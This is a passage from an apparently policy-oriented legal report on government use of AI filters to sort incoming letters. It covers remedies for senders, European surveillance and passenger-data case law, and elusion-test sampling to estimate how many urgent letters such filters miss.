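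A receipt could also put a claimant at serious risk if it says her letter was labelled "domestic abuse" and a violent partner opens her post or reads her phone. The receipt should therefore leave out the label, and the office should send it to a safe address where it has one. The claimant could get the label separately after proving her identity. For the same reason, people whose letters the scanner flags should get the same receipt as everyone else.

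#### A request for human reading

The claimant could then ask an official to read the letter. EU law guarantees human intervention in many solely automated decisions, but there is no general right to have a person read a document, though an authority could still offer this. The official would need the original scan, since the summary or label would still omit the same information. The office would also need a short time limit for urgent requests, perhaps one working day, because a reading within a month would be of little use to someone without food.

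#### A restored deadline

Suppose a man writes to give his new address and adds that he is appealing against a benefit decision. The language model labels the letter "change of address", and the appeal deadline passes. The office should treat the appeal as made on the day the letter arrived. Many legal systems already require this, so the man needs proof of what he sent and when, which a dated receipt and a stored copy would provide.

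It is harder to set a fair time limit for challenging the office itself. In England, a claim for judicial review must normally be brought within three months of the events complained of, although a court can extend the limit. Someone who learns after five months that a filter set her letter aside may be too late. Starting the period when she receives individual notice would be fairer, but authorities would reasonably want a final cut-off so that cases do not stay open indefinitely.

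The haulage firm needs its remedy before the decision. Restoring a deadline would not help it much, because the government is unlikely to reopen the consultation over one misfiled response once the road charge is in force. An authority could give every respondent a link to the themes assigned to their response, with two weeks to object before the analysis reaches the minister. The firm would then see that its point about the hospital's oxygen supply had been filed under "impact on business".

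#### Complaints by organisations

A single sender can rarely tell whether a faulty filter or a backlog caused a delay, but an advice centre with 200 similar cases might see a pattern. Organisations can also sue where individuals cannot. Dutch law lets civil society groups bring cases in the interests of the people they represent. In the SyRI case, the court declared the two writers' claims inadmissible but struck down the law because of claims by such groups.

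The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and EU countries may allow organisations to act without this authorisation. The second option is important when a filter misses someone's letter, because people who don't know about the omission will not authorise anyone. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, an organisation can also complain to a market surveillance authority if it has grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act.

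These cases take time, as Civio's seven years of litigation show, and they need an organisation willing to pay. They can change or stop a system, but they do not get a particular letter read. The person who sent the letter therefore still needs a receipt and a way to request human reading, even when an organisation can complain.

### Gaming and extra work

In SyRI, the state argued that people would adapt if they knew the warning signs. That is reasonable for fraud detection, because someone hiding income wants the program to overlook them. But a person asking for help usually wants to be noticed, and the filter would work better if honest senders adapted. If an office told people to write "I have no money for food" at the top of the page, it would probably miss fewer of those who need emergency payments.

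Some people would exaggerate the urgency of their letters. In the office that receives 10,000 letters a month, 200 additional false alarms would take ten hours to read at three minutes each, and urgent letters could wait longer if staff could not find the time. But the notice described here does not require the office to publish its thresholds or exact prompts. It could give those to a regulator or court, as the Court of Justice requires for disputed trade secrets. Disclosing prompts is riskier than disclosing general categories, because someone who knows the wording can more easily write instructions that the model will follow.

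The objection about workload depends on how many people would ask for human reading. If 2% of senders did, the office would have 200 extra letters to read, which would again take about ten hours a month. If 10% did, it would need 50 hours. At DWP, 2% would mean 500 letters and 25 hours of reading a day. These percentages are guesses, and the share could rise steeply if chatbots began adding a request for human reading to every letter they wrote. If everyone asked, the office would again have to read all its post.

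An office could keep these requests manageable by asking what makes the letter urgent and prioritizing danger, lack of food or an imminent deadline. It could also combine repeated requests about the same letter. Fees or long forms would reduce the number of requests further, but they would mostly deter people who are ill, afraid or poor at writing. Those people are already less likely to ask, so a low number of requests is not evidence that the filter misses few urgent letters.

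## What courts require of filters in surveillance and border control

A sender who doesn't know that a filter screened out her letter cannot ask an official to read it. People whose emails an intelligence service collects are in much the same position, because the service won't tell them. European courts have had to decide how to protect these people when a machine selects, from a mass of material, what an analyst will see. This is the closest European case law to document triage, though the applicants objected to the state reading their messages, not to its leaving them unread.

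### The four stages of bulk interception

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, intercepted internet traffic that crossed the country's borders and searched it for threats. Journalists and campaign groups complained that this breached their right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights treated bulk interception as a four-stage process that becomes more intrusive at each stage.

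The service begins by collecting messages in bulk. GCHQ chose the cables and other links most likely to carry foreign messages of interest and then apparently took everything that passed along them. It discarded some types of message almost immediately.

Software then applies search terms, called selectors, to what remains. A strong selector, such as an email address, points to a particular person, while a complex query matches a combination of features.

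Analysts examine nothing until this is done. In Britain, the matches went into an index, and analysts could open only what was in it. The selectors therefore had the same effect as a filter in an office where no one ever opens the slow queue. Before opening a message, analysts had to record why doing so was necessary and proportionate.

Finally, the service keeps the material, writes reports from it and may share it with other agencies. GCHQ normally kept selected messages for no more than a few months. It immediately deleted messages that matched no strong selector, unless it also ran complex queries on them, in which case it deleted them after a few days.

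The British government argued that meaningful interference began only when the software selected a message for examination. The Court disagreed and applied Article 8 to all four stages, although it did not regard collecting a message and immediately discarding it as a particularly significant interference. A department that sorts its post by machine therefore cannot assume that Article 8 applies only once an official opens a letter. But a court would probably see much less intrusion in this sorting than in interception, because the senders wanted the department to receive their letters.

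### The faults in the British control of selectors

The Court requires "end-to-end safeguards". The state must assess at every stage whether its measures are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government, though not necessarily a court, must authorise the operation at the outset. Independent supervisors must watch it while it runs, and an independent body must be able to review it afterwards.

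Selectors caused the most difficulty. The British and Dutch governments said that justifying them in advance would seriously weaken the system. The Court accepted that an application could not list every selector, since services use very many and need to change them, but it required applications to name at least the categories. If a strong selector is linked to an identifiable person, the service must also record a justification, and someone must check that justification separately before the search.

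The European Court of Human Rights found three main faults in the British system. A minister issued the warrants instead of an independent body, the applications did not name the categories of selectors, and analysts could add a selector for a particular person without prior approval. Analysts had to justify each of these selectors by choosing text from a drop-down menu and adding their own explanation. The Interception of Communications Commissioner, who inspected the agencies, was impressed by these explanations, but his inspections came after the searches. The Court considered his supervision independent and effective, but not enough to make up for the three faults. The certificates that limited what analysts could read were also very general, and one covered "material providing intelligence on terrorism".

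In a separate opinion in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, some of the judges warned that prior authorisation cannot protect people if the criteria are vague. They also thought internal approval was too weak for selectors aimed at a particular person. The warning about vagueness applies to document filters too, because an outsider who sees only the heading "vulnerability" knows very little about what she is approving. She also needs to see the sentence the model compares with each letter and the threshold for a flag.

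The judgment concerned an old law. Voorhoof (2021) notes in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* that Britain had by then updated its rules in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Under that Act, a judicial commissioner must approve a minister's decision to issue a bulk interception warrant.

### Sweden's court for search terms

On the same day, in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a system with much stronger control at the start. Sweden's signals agency, the FRA, needs a permit from a special court for each mission. It has to name the communication links it wants to use and the selectors, or at least the categories of selectors. A privacy representative sees the file and speaks for the interests of individuals in general. The agency may not use a selector that points directly to one person unless this is exceptionally important.

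The European Court of Human Rights noted that a court may struggle to assess proportionality if an application contains only categories, several thousand selectors, or strings of letters and numbers. A list of a language model's parameters would be even less useful, so anyone authorising a document filter would need test results as well as a description.

Sweden lost anyway, because of three weaknesses later in the process. It had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, its agency did not have to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence abroad, and its system for handling complaints was inadequate. Anyone could ask the Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate to check whether the agency had intercepted their messages lawfully, but the Inspectorate told them only that it had investigated. The Inspectorate also supervised the agency's everyday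 work, so it might have to judge its own supervision. The Court saw a risk that it would overlook a mistake to avoid criticism.

The Court also held that the law itself must require the agency to log each step, including every selector. In Sweden, only the agency's internal instructions required this. The Court considered this a shortcoming, although it saw no reason to think that the agency failed to keep its logs.

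Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) agrees with critics who think that the two judgments made mass surveillance normal. Whether or not they are right, the Court's approach has a limit. None of the eight points on which it now examines bulk interception, from the grounds for authorising it to the later review, concerns how many threats the selectors miss, so a state could satisfy all eight with selectors that find very little.

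### Matches in airline passenger data

An EU directive on passenger name records requires airlines to send a national passenger information unit the booking data of everyone who flies between the EU and other countries. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to identify people not yet under suspicion who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

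The unit must fix its criteria in advance and aim them at people it could reasonably suspect. The criteria must take account of circumstances that point away from guilt as well as towards it. Even neutrally worded criteria must not put people of a particular ethnic origin or religion, for instance, at a disadvantage. The unit must also review the criteria regularly and use its experience to reduce false matches.

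The Court concluded that requiring criteria to be fixed in advance rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". It also objected that such technology is opaque. If nobody can tell why a program matched a passenger, checking the match by hand may become pointless, and the passenger may be unable to challenge it in court.

Because the software works with unverified data and makes a "fairly substantial" number of false matches, the Court held that the suitability of the whole system essentially depends on the human check that follows. An official must examine each match individually, using clear and objective criteria. The unit may not pass on a match if this check gives no reasonable ground for suspicion, or if the result seems discriminatory. The authorities that receive a match must, where applicable, prefer the official's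 conclusion to the program's result. The unit must also document both the automated processing and the human check.

A passenger need not see the criteria while the authorities are handling the case, but she must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to go to court. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling gives data protection officers and national supervisory authorities strong rights of access to the criteria themselves.

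### A language model whose criteria nobody can write down

The ruling interprets the passenger data directive, so it does not govern how a benefits office handles its post. It also does not bind British courts. Its reasoning is still the best available guide to how the Court of Justice might view a language model that selects people.

A model with fixed parameters, such as BART-large-mnli, does not obviously fall under the ban on self-learning. However, *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, interprets the ban as also limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria. On that reading, a unit could not simply train a model on old cases, fix its parameters and call the result "pre-determined".

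The objection to opacity is harder to avoid, because a model can be opaque whether or not it is still learning. A passenger unit could instruct a model to "flag bookings that suggest drug smuggling", but that instruction would not be the criterion the model applies, and nobody could state the actual criterion or list the circumstances that count in a passenger's favour. Under this reasoning, using a language model to select passengers would probably be unlawful even if the model never changed.

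The Court wanted the passenger to be able to challenge the criteria. The unit could reply that officials can read the booking and decide whether it is suspicious without knowing why the model flagged someone. Researchers can also test for discrimination by changing one detail at a time, as Rickman did with the gender in care records. This reasonably answers part of the problem, but a test shows only how the model treated the cases in it.

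Giving the model a narrower job would reduce the difficulty. It could answer factual questions about a letter, such as whether the writer says she has no money for food, while written rules determine what happens after each answer. Officials and courts could read the rules and check the answers against the letter. But the model might still misread the letter, and the rules would not cover any danger nobody had thought to ask about.

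### The AI Act's exclusion for national security

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems that a public or private body supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service in the EU can therefore have a language model rank intercepted messages without meeting the Act's requirements on testing, logging or human oversight.

The Act does not exclude police work or border control as such, and because of the word "exclusively", it still covers a system supplied for both intelligence and civilian use. A ministry therefore could not take its mailbox filter outside the Act by having it also look for security threats.

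The Convention has no equivalent exclusion. It gives states wide discretion over how to protect national security, but the Strasbourg court still examined how the British and Swedish services chose their search terms. If an intelligence service uses a language model for the same purpose, the Convention's safeguards apply even though the Act's do not.

### Protecting people whom the filter leaves out

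Surveillance poses the least risk to a person when the machine discards her message at once, but the same treatment would be the worst result for the claimant who wrote that she had no money for food. Several safeguards from the surveillance and border cases therefore work badly for sorting mail sent to government, and some would do harm.

Quick deletion protects people from a state that wants to keep their messages, but it also destroys any evidence that a filter missed an urgent letter. A benefits office must also limit how long it keeps sensitive letters, but it should keep the unflagged ones long enough for someone to check them and for senders to complain.

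Pressure to reduce false matches can also hurt the people a filter is meant to help. In the office that receives 100 urgent letters a month, the filter flags 300 letters, 60 of them urgent. If a manager raised the threshold, the filter might flag only 100 letters, 40 of them urgent. Precision would double from 20% to 40%, which is an improvement by the standard of the passenger data ruling. But recall would fall from 60% to 40%, leaving 20 more people waiting for help, and an official who reviewed every flagged letter would not find them.

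A flag can also harm someone. If a scanner marks a letter "domestic abuse" and a list of such letters circulates in the department, the writer has reason to care who sees the list and how long the department keeps it. Fraud filters are even closer to the passenger case, because the people they select usually want to be left alone. The surveillance safeguards fit the flagged letters in both examples well.

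A sender whose letter was not flagged needs a different argument under the Convention, because she is complaining that the state failed to act, not that it intruded. Since *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the Strasbourg court has asked in cases about threats to life whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person. A letter on a department's server that describes such a risk is some evidence that the department ought to have known. It is not conclusive, because the court also avoids placing an impossible burden on authorities. Most urgent letters, moreover, involve no threat to life.

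#### Criteria and records

Prior authorisation transfers well if it covers a filter's categories, its threshold and the lowest acceptable recall. Someone outside the team that runs the filter could approve these before it goes live. Later changes could follow the distinction between selectors and their categories. Developers could improve the wording of a label without permission as long as recall stayed above the agreed level, but dropping "domestic abuse" from the list of categories or raising the threshold would need fresh approval. Without a distinction like this, the office would either have to seek approval every week or start avoiding improvements.

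Record-keeping also carries over to letter triage, but the records have to cover the letters nobody read. An analyst's search log shows what she chose to look at, while a document filter's log needs to include the score, threshold and model version for every letter, including those it didn't flag. A department could promise this in its own guidance, but the Swedish judgment shows why a legal duty is better. The managers who write internal guidance can also change it when storage becomes expensive.

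### Independent supervision in place of individual complaint

A complaints system does not protect people who don't know they have something to complain about, so surveillance law has inspectors check on their behalf. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the British Commissioner's office inspected all nine interception agencies in 2016 and examined 970 warrants, equal to 61% of the number in force at the end of the year. Inspectors selected warrants covering different crimes and threats, spent days reading the papers and then interviewed staff. The agencies had two months to report what they had done about the inspectors' recommendations. Sweden's Inspectorate made 102 inspections in eight years and could order the agency to stop collecting signals or destroy those it had collected.

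Anyone who believed that the British services had intercepted their messages could also complain, without proof, to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which could demand secret documents, award compensation and cancel a warrant. The Court thought that such a remedy may even offer better guarantees than one that depends on notifying people. The body providing it must be independent of the government, give reasons and be able to bind the service.

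A benefits office can't use these cases to justify keeping its filter secret. The Court accepted surveillance without notice because notice could defeat its purpose or be impossible to give. An office that sorts letters from people asking for help knows where most of them live and has little to lose by telling them about the filter. It therefore needs individual notice as well as inspection, which matters most for people who never respond to a notice, perhaps because they are ill or cannot read it.

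Existing reviews of document filters fall short of this standard. The Government Internal Audit Agency has reviewed Whitemail, but the agency is part of the Treasury and so is not independent of the government. The lack of an independent check on whole projects also counted against the Dutch state in the SyRI case. Under the Swedish ruling, inspectors should not handle complaints about work they have supervised.

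Inspectors of a document filter in a post room would also have to open letters that the filter did not flag. The British inspectors mostly examined why analysts had chosen particular searches, which is the right question when the danger is that the state reads too much. A separate commissioner for every mailbox would be far too expensive, but one inspectorate could cover many departments and begin with filters that look for people in danger.

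## How to audit what a filter misses

An inspector who checks letters that a filter did not flag has to know how many to read and what they can conclude from the result. Lawyers have dealt with the same problem for years because they use software to find relevant documents among the millions a company may hold. Their method also works for government letters, and it takes a large department less work than one might expect.

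### What a check of the flagged letters leaves out

Suppose an office receives 25,000 letters, of which 500 are urgent. Its filter flags 600 letters, and 400 of these are urgent. Staff who read all 600 can calculate the filter's precision, which is 400 out of 600, or 67%. They cannot calculate its recall, because they don't know how many of the other 24,400 letters are urgent. The flagged letters would look the same whether the rest included no urgent letters, which would make recall 100%, or 1,600, which would make it 20%.

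In this example the discard pile contains 100 urgent letters, so recall is 80%. Reading the whole pile to find this out would take 1,220 hours at three minutes a letter. An elusion test is a cheaper way to estimate it. People read a random sample of the discard pile and count the letters that the filter should have flagged. The share they find is an estimate of the elusion rate, which here is really 100 out of 24,400, or 0.41%. Recall then follows from

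estimated recall = *F* / (*F* + *N* × *x*/*n*)

where *F* is the number of urgent letters among those flagged, *N* is the size of the discard pile, *n* is the size of the sample and *x* is the number of urgent letters in it.

The elusion rate is misleading by itself. Only 500 of the 25,000 letters are urgent, so a filter that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of 2%, which makes a rate of 0.41% less impressive than it sounds.

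### Elusion tests in litigation

In civil cases in the United States and England, each side normally has to hand over relevant documents, and the other side has good reason to ask whether any are missing. In City of Rockford, a 2018 American case, the parties had agreed to search by keyword. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, a law firm's note, reports that the court found it reasonable and proportionate to sample the documents the keyword search had not selected. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* points out that lawyers more often use this sampling test on predictive software. It works for both, since the people reading the sample don't need to know how the filter made its choices.

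Finding even a few relevant documents in a sample can mean that a filter missed many more. In a 2023 patent dispute about cooling fans worn round the neck, one company sampled 2,397 documents from a set of 590,706 and found two more relevant ones, according to the decision on FindLaw. That suggests there were about 490 in the whole set, though the result is compatible with any number from about 60 to 1,780.

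The law firm Sidley explains that the pile in such a test includes documents that reviewers rejected, as well as those that the search terms missed. A post room audit should likewise include letters that staff dismissed. If staff wrongly dismiss 40 of the 400 urgent letters that the filter flagged, they recognise only 360 of the 500, and the recall of the whole procedure is 72%. An auditor who sampled only the filter's discards would overlook those 40, count 360 successes and 100 misses, and report 78%. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, also warns that sampling the discards alone can overestimate recall.

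England's High Court first ruled on predictive coding software in 2016, in a dispute over tens of millions of pounds. One company's back-up tapes held 17.6 million files, or 3.1 million without duplicates, and searching them by hand would have cost several million pounds. In *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*, Matthews (2016) approved the parties' plan for a lawyer to classify 1,600 to 1,800 documents and for the software to learn from these and sort the rest.

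For the quality checks that come next, the parties set the sample sizes in advance, based on the confidence level and margin of error they want. Reviewers then classify the sampled documents without seeing the software's answer, and a senior reviewer examines the disagreements. They repeat this, usually for at least four rounds, until the disagreements fall within an agreed tolerance. The judgment does not use the term "elusion test", and the samples it describes check the software's decisions in general.

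A department could copy both of these precautions. Setting the sample size beforehand prevents it from stopping once the result looks good, and blind reading prevents readers from skimming letters because they know the filter rejected them. But the department would face no opponent like the other parties in *Pyrrho*, who had their own lawyers and a strong interest in a thorough search. People who write to a benefits office have nobody to negotiate the margin of error for them.

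### How many letters to read

The table shows what an auditor could conclude from three possible samples of the 24,400 discarded letters. The limits have 95% confidence, which means that at least about 95% of repeated samples would give limits containing the true number.

| Letters read | Urgent letters found | Missed letters in the whole pile | Recall | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | up to about 244 | at least 62% | 15 hours |
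| 2,400 | 10 | about 49 to 187 | about 68% to 89% | 120 hours |
| 6,000 | 0 | up to about 12 | at least 97% | 300 hours |

The upper limits for samples with no urgent letters come from the rule of three. If a share *p* of the pile is urgent, the chance of finding none in *n* letters is about (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Finding none in a sample of 300 therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only elusion rates above 1%. At a rate of 1%, the pile of 24,400 would still contain 244 urgent letters.

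Small samples also quite often contain no urgent letters even when the filter is missing some. If 100 of the discarded letters are urgent, an auditor who reads 300 at random has about a 29% chance of finding none. A manager could then truthfully report that the check found no problem, even though the filter was missing one urgent letter in five.

The middle sample would take about 120 hours to read whether the filter handled 25,000 letters or many times more. DWP receives about 25,000 whitemail documents every day. If it spread a sample of 2,400 over a year's discards and found ten urgent letters, the range for recall would be the same, provided that the filter flagged the same share of the post with the same precision. The reading would take ten hours a month, which is little for a department of that size. However, the result would be an average for the year, so it could hide a bad month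 after a change of model.

### Rare dangers and small groups

A sample large enough to measure overall recall may include none of the worst cases. Suppose five of the 100 missed letters mention suicide. A sample of 2,400 covers about a tenth of the pile, so it has a 60% chance of including none of the five. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* explains that useful estimates take more and more work when the documents in question are very rare.

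One solution is to read more where misses are likely. Suppose 1,000 discarded letters scored just below the threshold. An auditor reads all of them and finds 80 urgent ones, then reads a random 1,400 of the other 23,400 and finds one more. The estimate is about 97 missed letters (80 plus about 17 among the other 23,400), with a 95% range of about 80 to 173. The simple random sample took the same amount of reading and gave a range of 49 to 187. This method works only if misses cluster near the threshold, and the auditor still has to sample the rest of the pile for urgent letters with very low scores.

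Small groups need their own samples. Suppose 500 of the 25,000 letters are handwritten in a language other than English, and about 490 of these end up in the discard pile. A random sample of 2,400 discarded letters would include about 48 of them. Even if none of the 48 were urgent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 30 urgent letters missed among the 490, which is too high to be useful when the group may have sent only ten urgent letters. Reading all 490 would take about 25 hours. An auditor can select letters by handwriting or language without knowing anyone's ethnicity or health, but comparing disabled and non-disabled senders would require information that DWP says it removes before its model processes the text.

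### Recall when language models screen documents

Neither DWP nor the Foreign Office has published an elusion test of its language model. The closest measurements come from litigation and systematic reviews, in which researchers search thousands of abstracts for the studies relevant to a question.

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed a test on 45,004 documents from an archive about the American opioid industry. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 relevant. A commercial generative AI tool had found 87.7% of these (95% range 78% to 94%), with a precision of 28.6%. An older machine learning tool from the same supplier seemed much worse, with a recall of 64.4%.

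That comparison was unfair. Junior lawyers had reviewed the older tool's selection and removed what they considered irrelevant, but nobody had done this to the newer tool's selection. Without the lawyers' review, the older tool had a recall of 97.2%. With it, the newer tool's recall fell to 59.5%. The human check after the filter therefore lost more of the documents that the expert wanted than the generative tool did. (Cormack and Grossman also recommend a third method, which they developed themselves.)

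The lawyers were not necessarily wrong, because relevance is partly a matter of judgement. Cormack and Grossman cite an earlier study in which one expert classified the same documents twice. Of the documents he put in a category at least once, he put only 60% to 81% there both times. "Urgent" is no easier to define than "relevant", so an auditor needs a written definition of urgency and a second reader for doubtful letters. Without them, a low recall figure may only mean that she and the office disagree about what is urgent.

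Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, had people and models screen the same 1,131 records for a review of gaze research. The researchers later confirmed from the full texts that 316 were eligible. A lead reviewer, a team of four trained assistants and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found about 82% to 83% of the eligible records and kept 42% to 45% of all the records. Gemini 3.1 found 84% but kept 57%. Both models found fewer eligible records when given all the records at once instead of in batches.

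These figures may be too high because nobody read the full texts of 209 records that the workflows feeding into the review had rejected, and the researchers could not obtain the full texts of another 63. Figalová and colleagues therefore call their measure "operational recall" and do not count the unread records as correct exclusions. A department that counts every unopened letter as correctly sorted could overstate how well its filter works.

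The two runs of GPT-5.4 used the same instructions and had nearly the same recall, but they classified 94 records differently. Of these, 29 were eligible studies that only one run kept. Even when recall is stable, then, whether a particular sender's letter is flagged can depend a good deal on chance. Keeping a letter if either run flags it would catch more urgent ones, but staff would have more letters to read.

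Results from medical reviews vary widely. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90% to 100% of the eligible studies in five reviews, and Qwen 2.5 found 77% to 89%. One of the reviews had only 20 eligible studies, so even a model that found all of them could have a true miss rate of up to 14%. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* reports that small models can find every relevant record if the researchers accept many irrelevant ones. But in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Llama 3.3 found 67.5% of the relevant papers and Llama 4 Scout found 80%, and the researchers concluded that neither should exclude papers on its own.

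The choice of prompt also affects how much a filter misses. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening* tested 515 prompts on Llama and Mistral models in 12,360 runs. Average recall was 83.6%, but the prompts with the best F1 scores, which balance precision and recall, reached only 72.2% recall when used to preselect papers. A department that picks its prompt by F1 could choose one that misses more people.

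All of this evidence comes from typed text in a fairly uniform style, and most of the medical studies used models that are now old. Recall can range from two thirds to 100% with similar tools, so a department such as DWP can't infer its own recall from these figures and has to measure it.

### How DWP tested Whitemail

During development, DWP tested Whitemail on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted letters from its real post. DWP reports that the model handled the test data "without failure".

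A model that gets 15 out of 15 answers right could still have an error rate of up to about 18%, since a model that fails 18% of the time has a one in twenty chance of getting all 15 right. At that rate, a filter would miss 90 of the 500 urgent letters in the example. Lowering that upper limit to 5% takes about 60 correct answers in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

This calculation favours DWP because it treats the 15 documents as a random sample of real letters. Software or staff producing a synthetic letter about domestic abuse start from that topic, and will probably make it clearer than a frightened claimant would. The developers also used the test documents to adjust the label wording and thresholds, so a perfect score shows mainly that they fitted the settings to those documents. To learn how the model handles other documents, they would have needed a separate set that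 they had not used for tuning.

DWP then ran the model in a controlled production environment, where people reviewed its outputs every day and refined the thresholds further. This was a more serious test because it used the department's actual post. However, if the reviewers saw only the letters that the Vulnerability Scanner flagged, they could measure precision but not recall. DWP reports that precision improved after the adjustments. If the adjustments raised the thresholds, recall probably fell, and reviewers who saw only flagged letters would not have noticed.

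The daily review may also have covered letters the scanner didn't flag. Those letters get a topic label, and a reviewer checking whether "change of address" was right could have noticed a mention of violence on page two. DWP does not say how many unflagged letters reviewers read, if any. It lists recall among its measures, but recall on the synthetic documents would be weak evidence of recall on real post.

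### Journal messages and synthetic emails

DWP publishes a recall of 79.7% for its older keyword tool, which flags urgent messages in Universal Credit journals. To build the tool, DWP used 53,635 urgent messages and a random sample of 5,354,268 others, and set aside a fifth of the data for testing. If the recall was measured on a test set of this size, with over 10,000 urgent messages, the sampling error would be less than one percentage point either way. The labels are a greater source of doubt because they depend on keywords, and a large sample does not correct for that.

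DWP monitors this tool on a dashboard and can retrain the model if "accuracy or precision become unacceptable". These criteria leave out recall. If claimants started to describe danger in words the tool misses, precision could stay at 15% and accuracy would hardly change, so neither would trigger retraining.

DWP is nevertheless in a good position to measure recall, because case managers read every message and can record the tool's misses by flagging those messages themselves. Some will not bother to flag a message they have already dealt with, so DWP would also need to check a random sample of unflagged messages.

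The British government has also built a tool that generates test emails. Government Digital Service's *How we used AI to help government manage its email backlog* (2026) describes Project Kestrel, which aims to help records staff decide what to keep from mailboxes that have grown for years. Real emails contain personal and legally protected information, so the team used a tool called Tiger Heron to write realistic ones with language models. A second tool, Cuckoo, groups emails by content so that staff can focus on the groups that matter most. The groups they choose not to open are in effect discarded. The team has tested Cuckoo only in a controlled environment and gives no recall or error rate.

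Synthetic letters are useful for audits because the tester knows in advance which ones are urgent. An office could add 50 urgent ones to its post every month and count how many the filter flags. A drop from 45 to 30 after the supplier changed the model would be a clear warning, even if 45 out of 50 was never a reliable estimate of the share of real urgent letters the filter flags. Staff would have to remove the test letters before anyone acted on them.

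### What an office has to keep

An elusion test needs only the original letters and a list of the ones the filter flagged. DWP's description suggests that Whitemail could already be tested this way, since the department keeps scanned letters in a document repository and each has a unique number. If DWP has kept the daily reports, an auditor could draw a random sample of the scans and leave out those that appeared in the reports.

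To explain a miss, an auditor needs the same record needed to explain a label to the sender: the text the model received, the prompt or label sentences, the score, the threshold and the queue. She also needs the model version and settings, and the time a person first opened the letter.

Because DWP deletes the data it uses to classify letters, an auditor could discover that Whitemail had missed a letter about violence but might never learn whether the handwriting software, the redaction or the model caused the error. Rerunning the letter would not settle this if the software had changed. A generative model might give a different answer even if nothing had changed, as the two runs of GPT-5.4 show, so the office has to save the original output.

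The AI Act requires some of these records for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that the provider and the authority can identify risks and monitor how it works. The article lists minimum entries for remote biometric identification but none for document filters, so a provider could argue that logging the flagged letters is enough. That would be a poor reading, because the provider and the authority can't identify the risk of missed letters from a log that omits the unflagged ones. Article 26(6) sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Neither article requires the authority to keep the letters themselves.

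The GDPR and its British version allow an authority to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for its purpose, and letters about violence or suicide are among the most sensitive documents it holds. A second copy of every letter, with the model's assessment of the writer attached, would be a serious risk if it leaked. But the same law requires the authority to be able to show that it handles data fairly and accurately, which is difficult if it has deleted the evidence. Checking the filter is therefore a legitimate reason to keep some data, but not to keep everything indefinitely.

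Sampling reduces the conflict. The office could select letters at random on arrival, store the complete record only for those letters, and restrict access to the auditors. With the sample of 2,400 a year, DWP would keep a full record of fewer than one in 2,000 of its whitemail documents. For the others, it could keep a short log with the reference number, score, model version and queue. It would still need to keep the original letters long enough to deal with complaints.

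### What audit offices have found, and who can order an audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) covers 70 government organisations that were using or had used 433 AI systems. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether performance met expectations, in some cases because they had never set goals. Only 5% of all 433 systems were in the public register. The audit also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, because low-risk systems face fewer requirements.

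It counted about two thirds of the systems as mainly improving internal processes, without a direct impact on citizens. Software that analyses large volumes of documents fits this description. A filter that sorts incoming letters could easily be counted the same way, although a missed letter affects its sender directly.

The Dutch court of audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer, also examines individual algorithms. Its *Algoritmes getoetst* checked nine against a framework the court had made public, and its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) on the justice ministry includes an audit of iTrechter, a police algorithm. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that justice ministry inspectors criticised the probation service for using error-ridden algorithms to assess the risk of reoffending in some 44,000 cases a year.

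In Britain, the National Audit Office (NAO) checks government spending for Parliament. *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) describes informing trust in public sector AI as central to the office's future role. The NAO has already reviewed the Department for Work and Pensions' work on fraud and found fairness concerns, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*. The EU's auditors are at an earlier stage. The European Court of Auditors' *ECA AI Strategy 2026-2030* lists a plan to adopt upcoming requirements for auditing AI. None of these documents reports the recall of a filter for letters.

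DWP already has the skills to make this measurement. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the department estimates fraud and error by statistical sampling. It measures five or six benefits a year this way, and 91% of its benefit spending in 2025–26 was covered by sampling. The method is essentially the same as an elusion test, since people check a random sample of cases and scale up the errors they find.

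Misfiled letters could distort those estimates. DWP counts an underpayment as official error if its own delay or mistake caused it. If a claimant receives too little because she did not report a change, DWP counts the underpayment as "unfulfilled eligibility", a separate category estimated at £3.7 billion in 2025–26. Suppose she did report the change by letter, but a wrong label sent the letter to a team that never dealt with it. A reviewer who couldn't find the letter in her file might blame her for the department's error.

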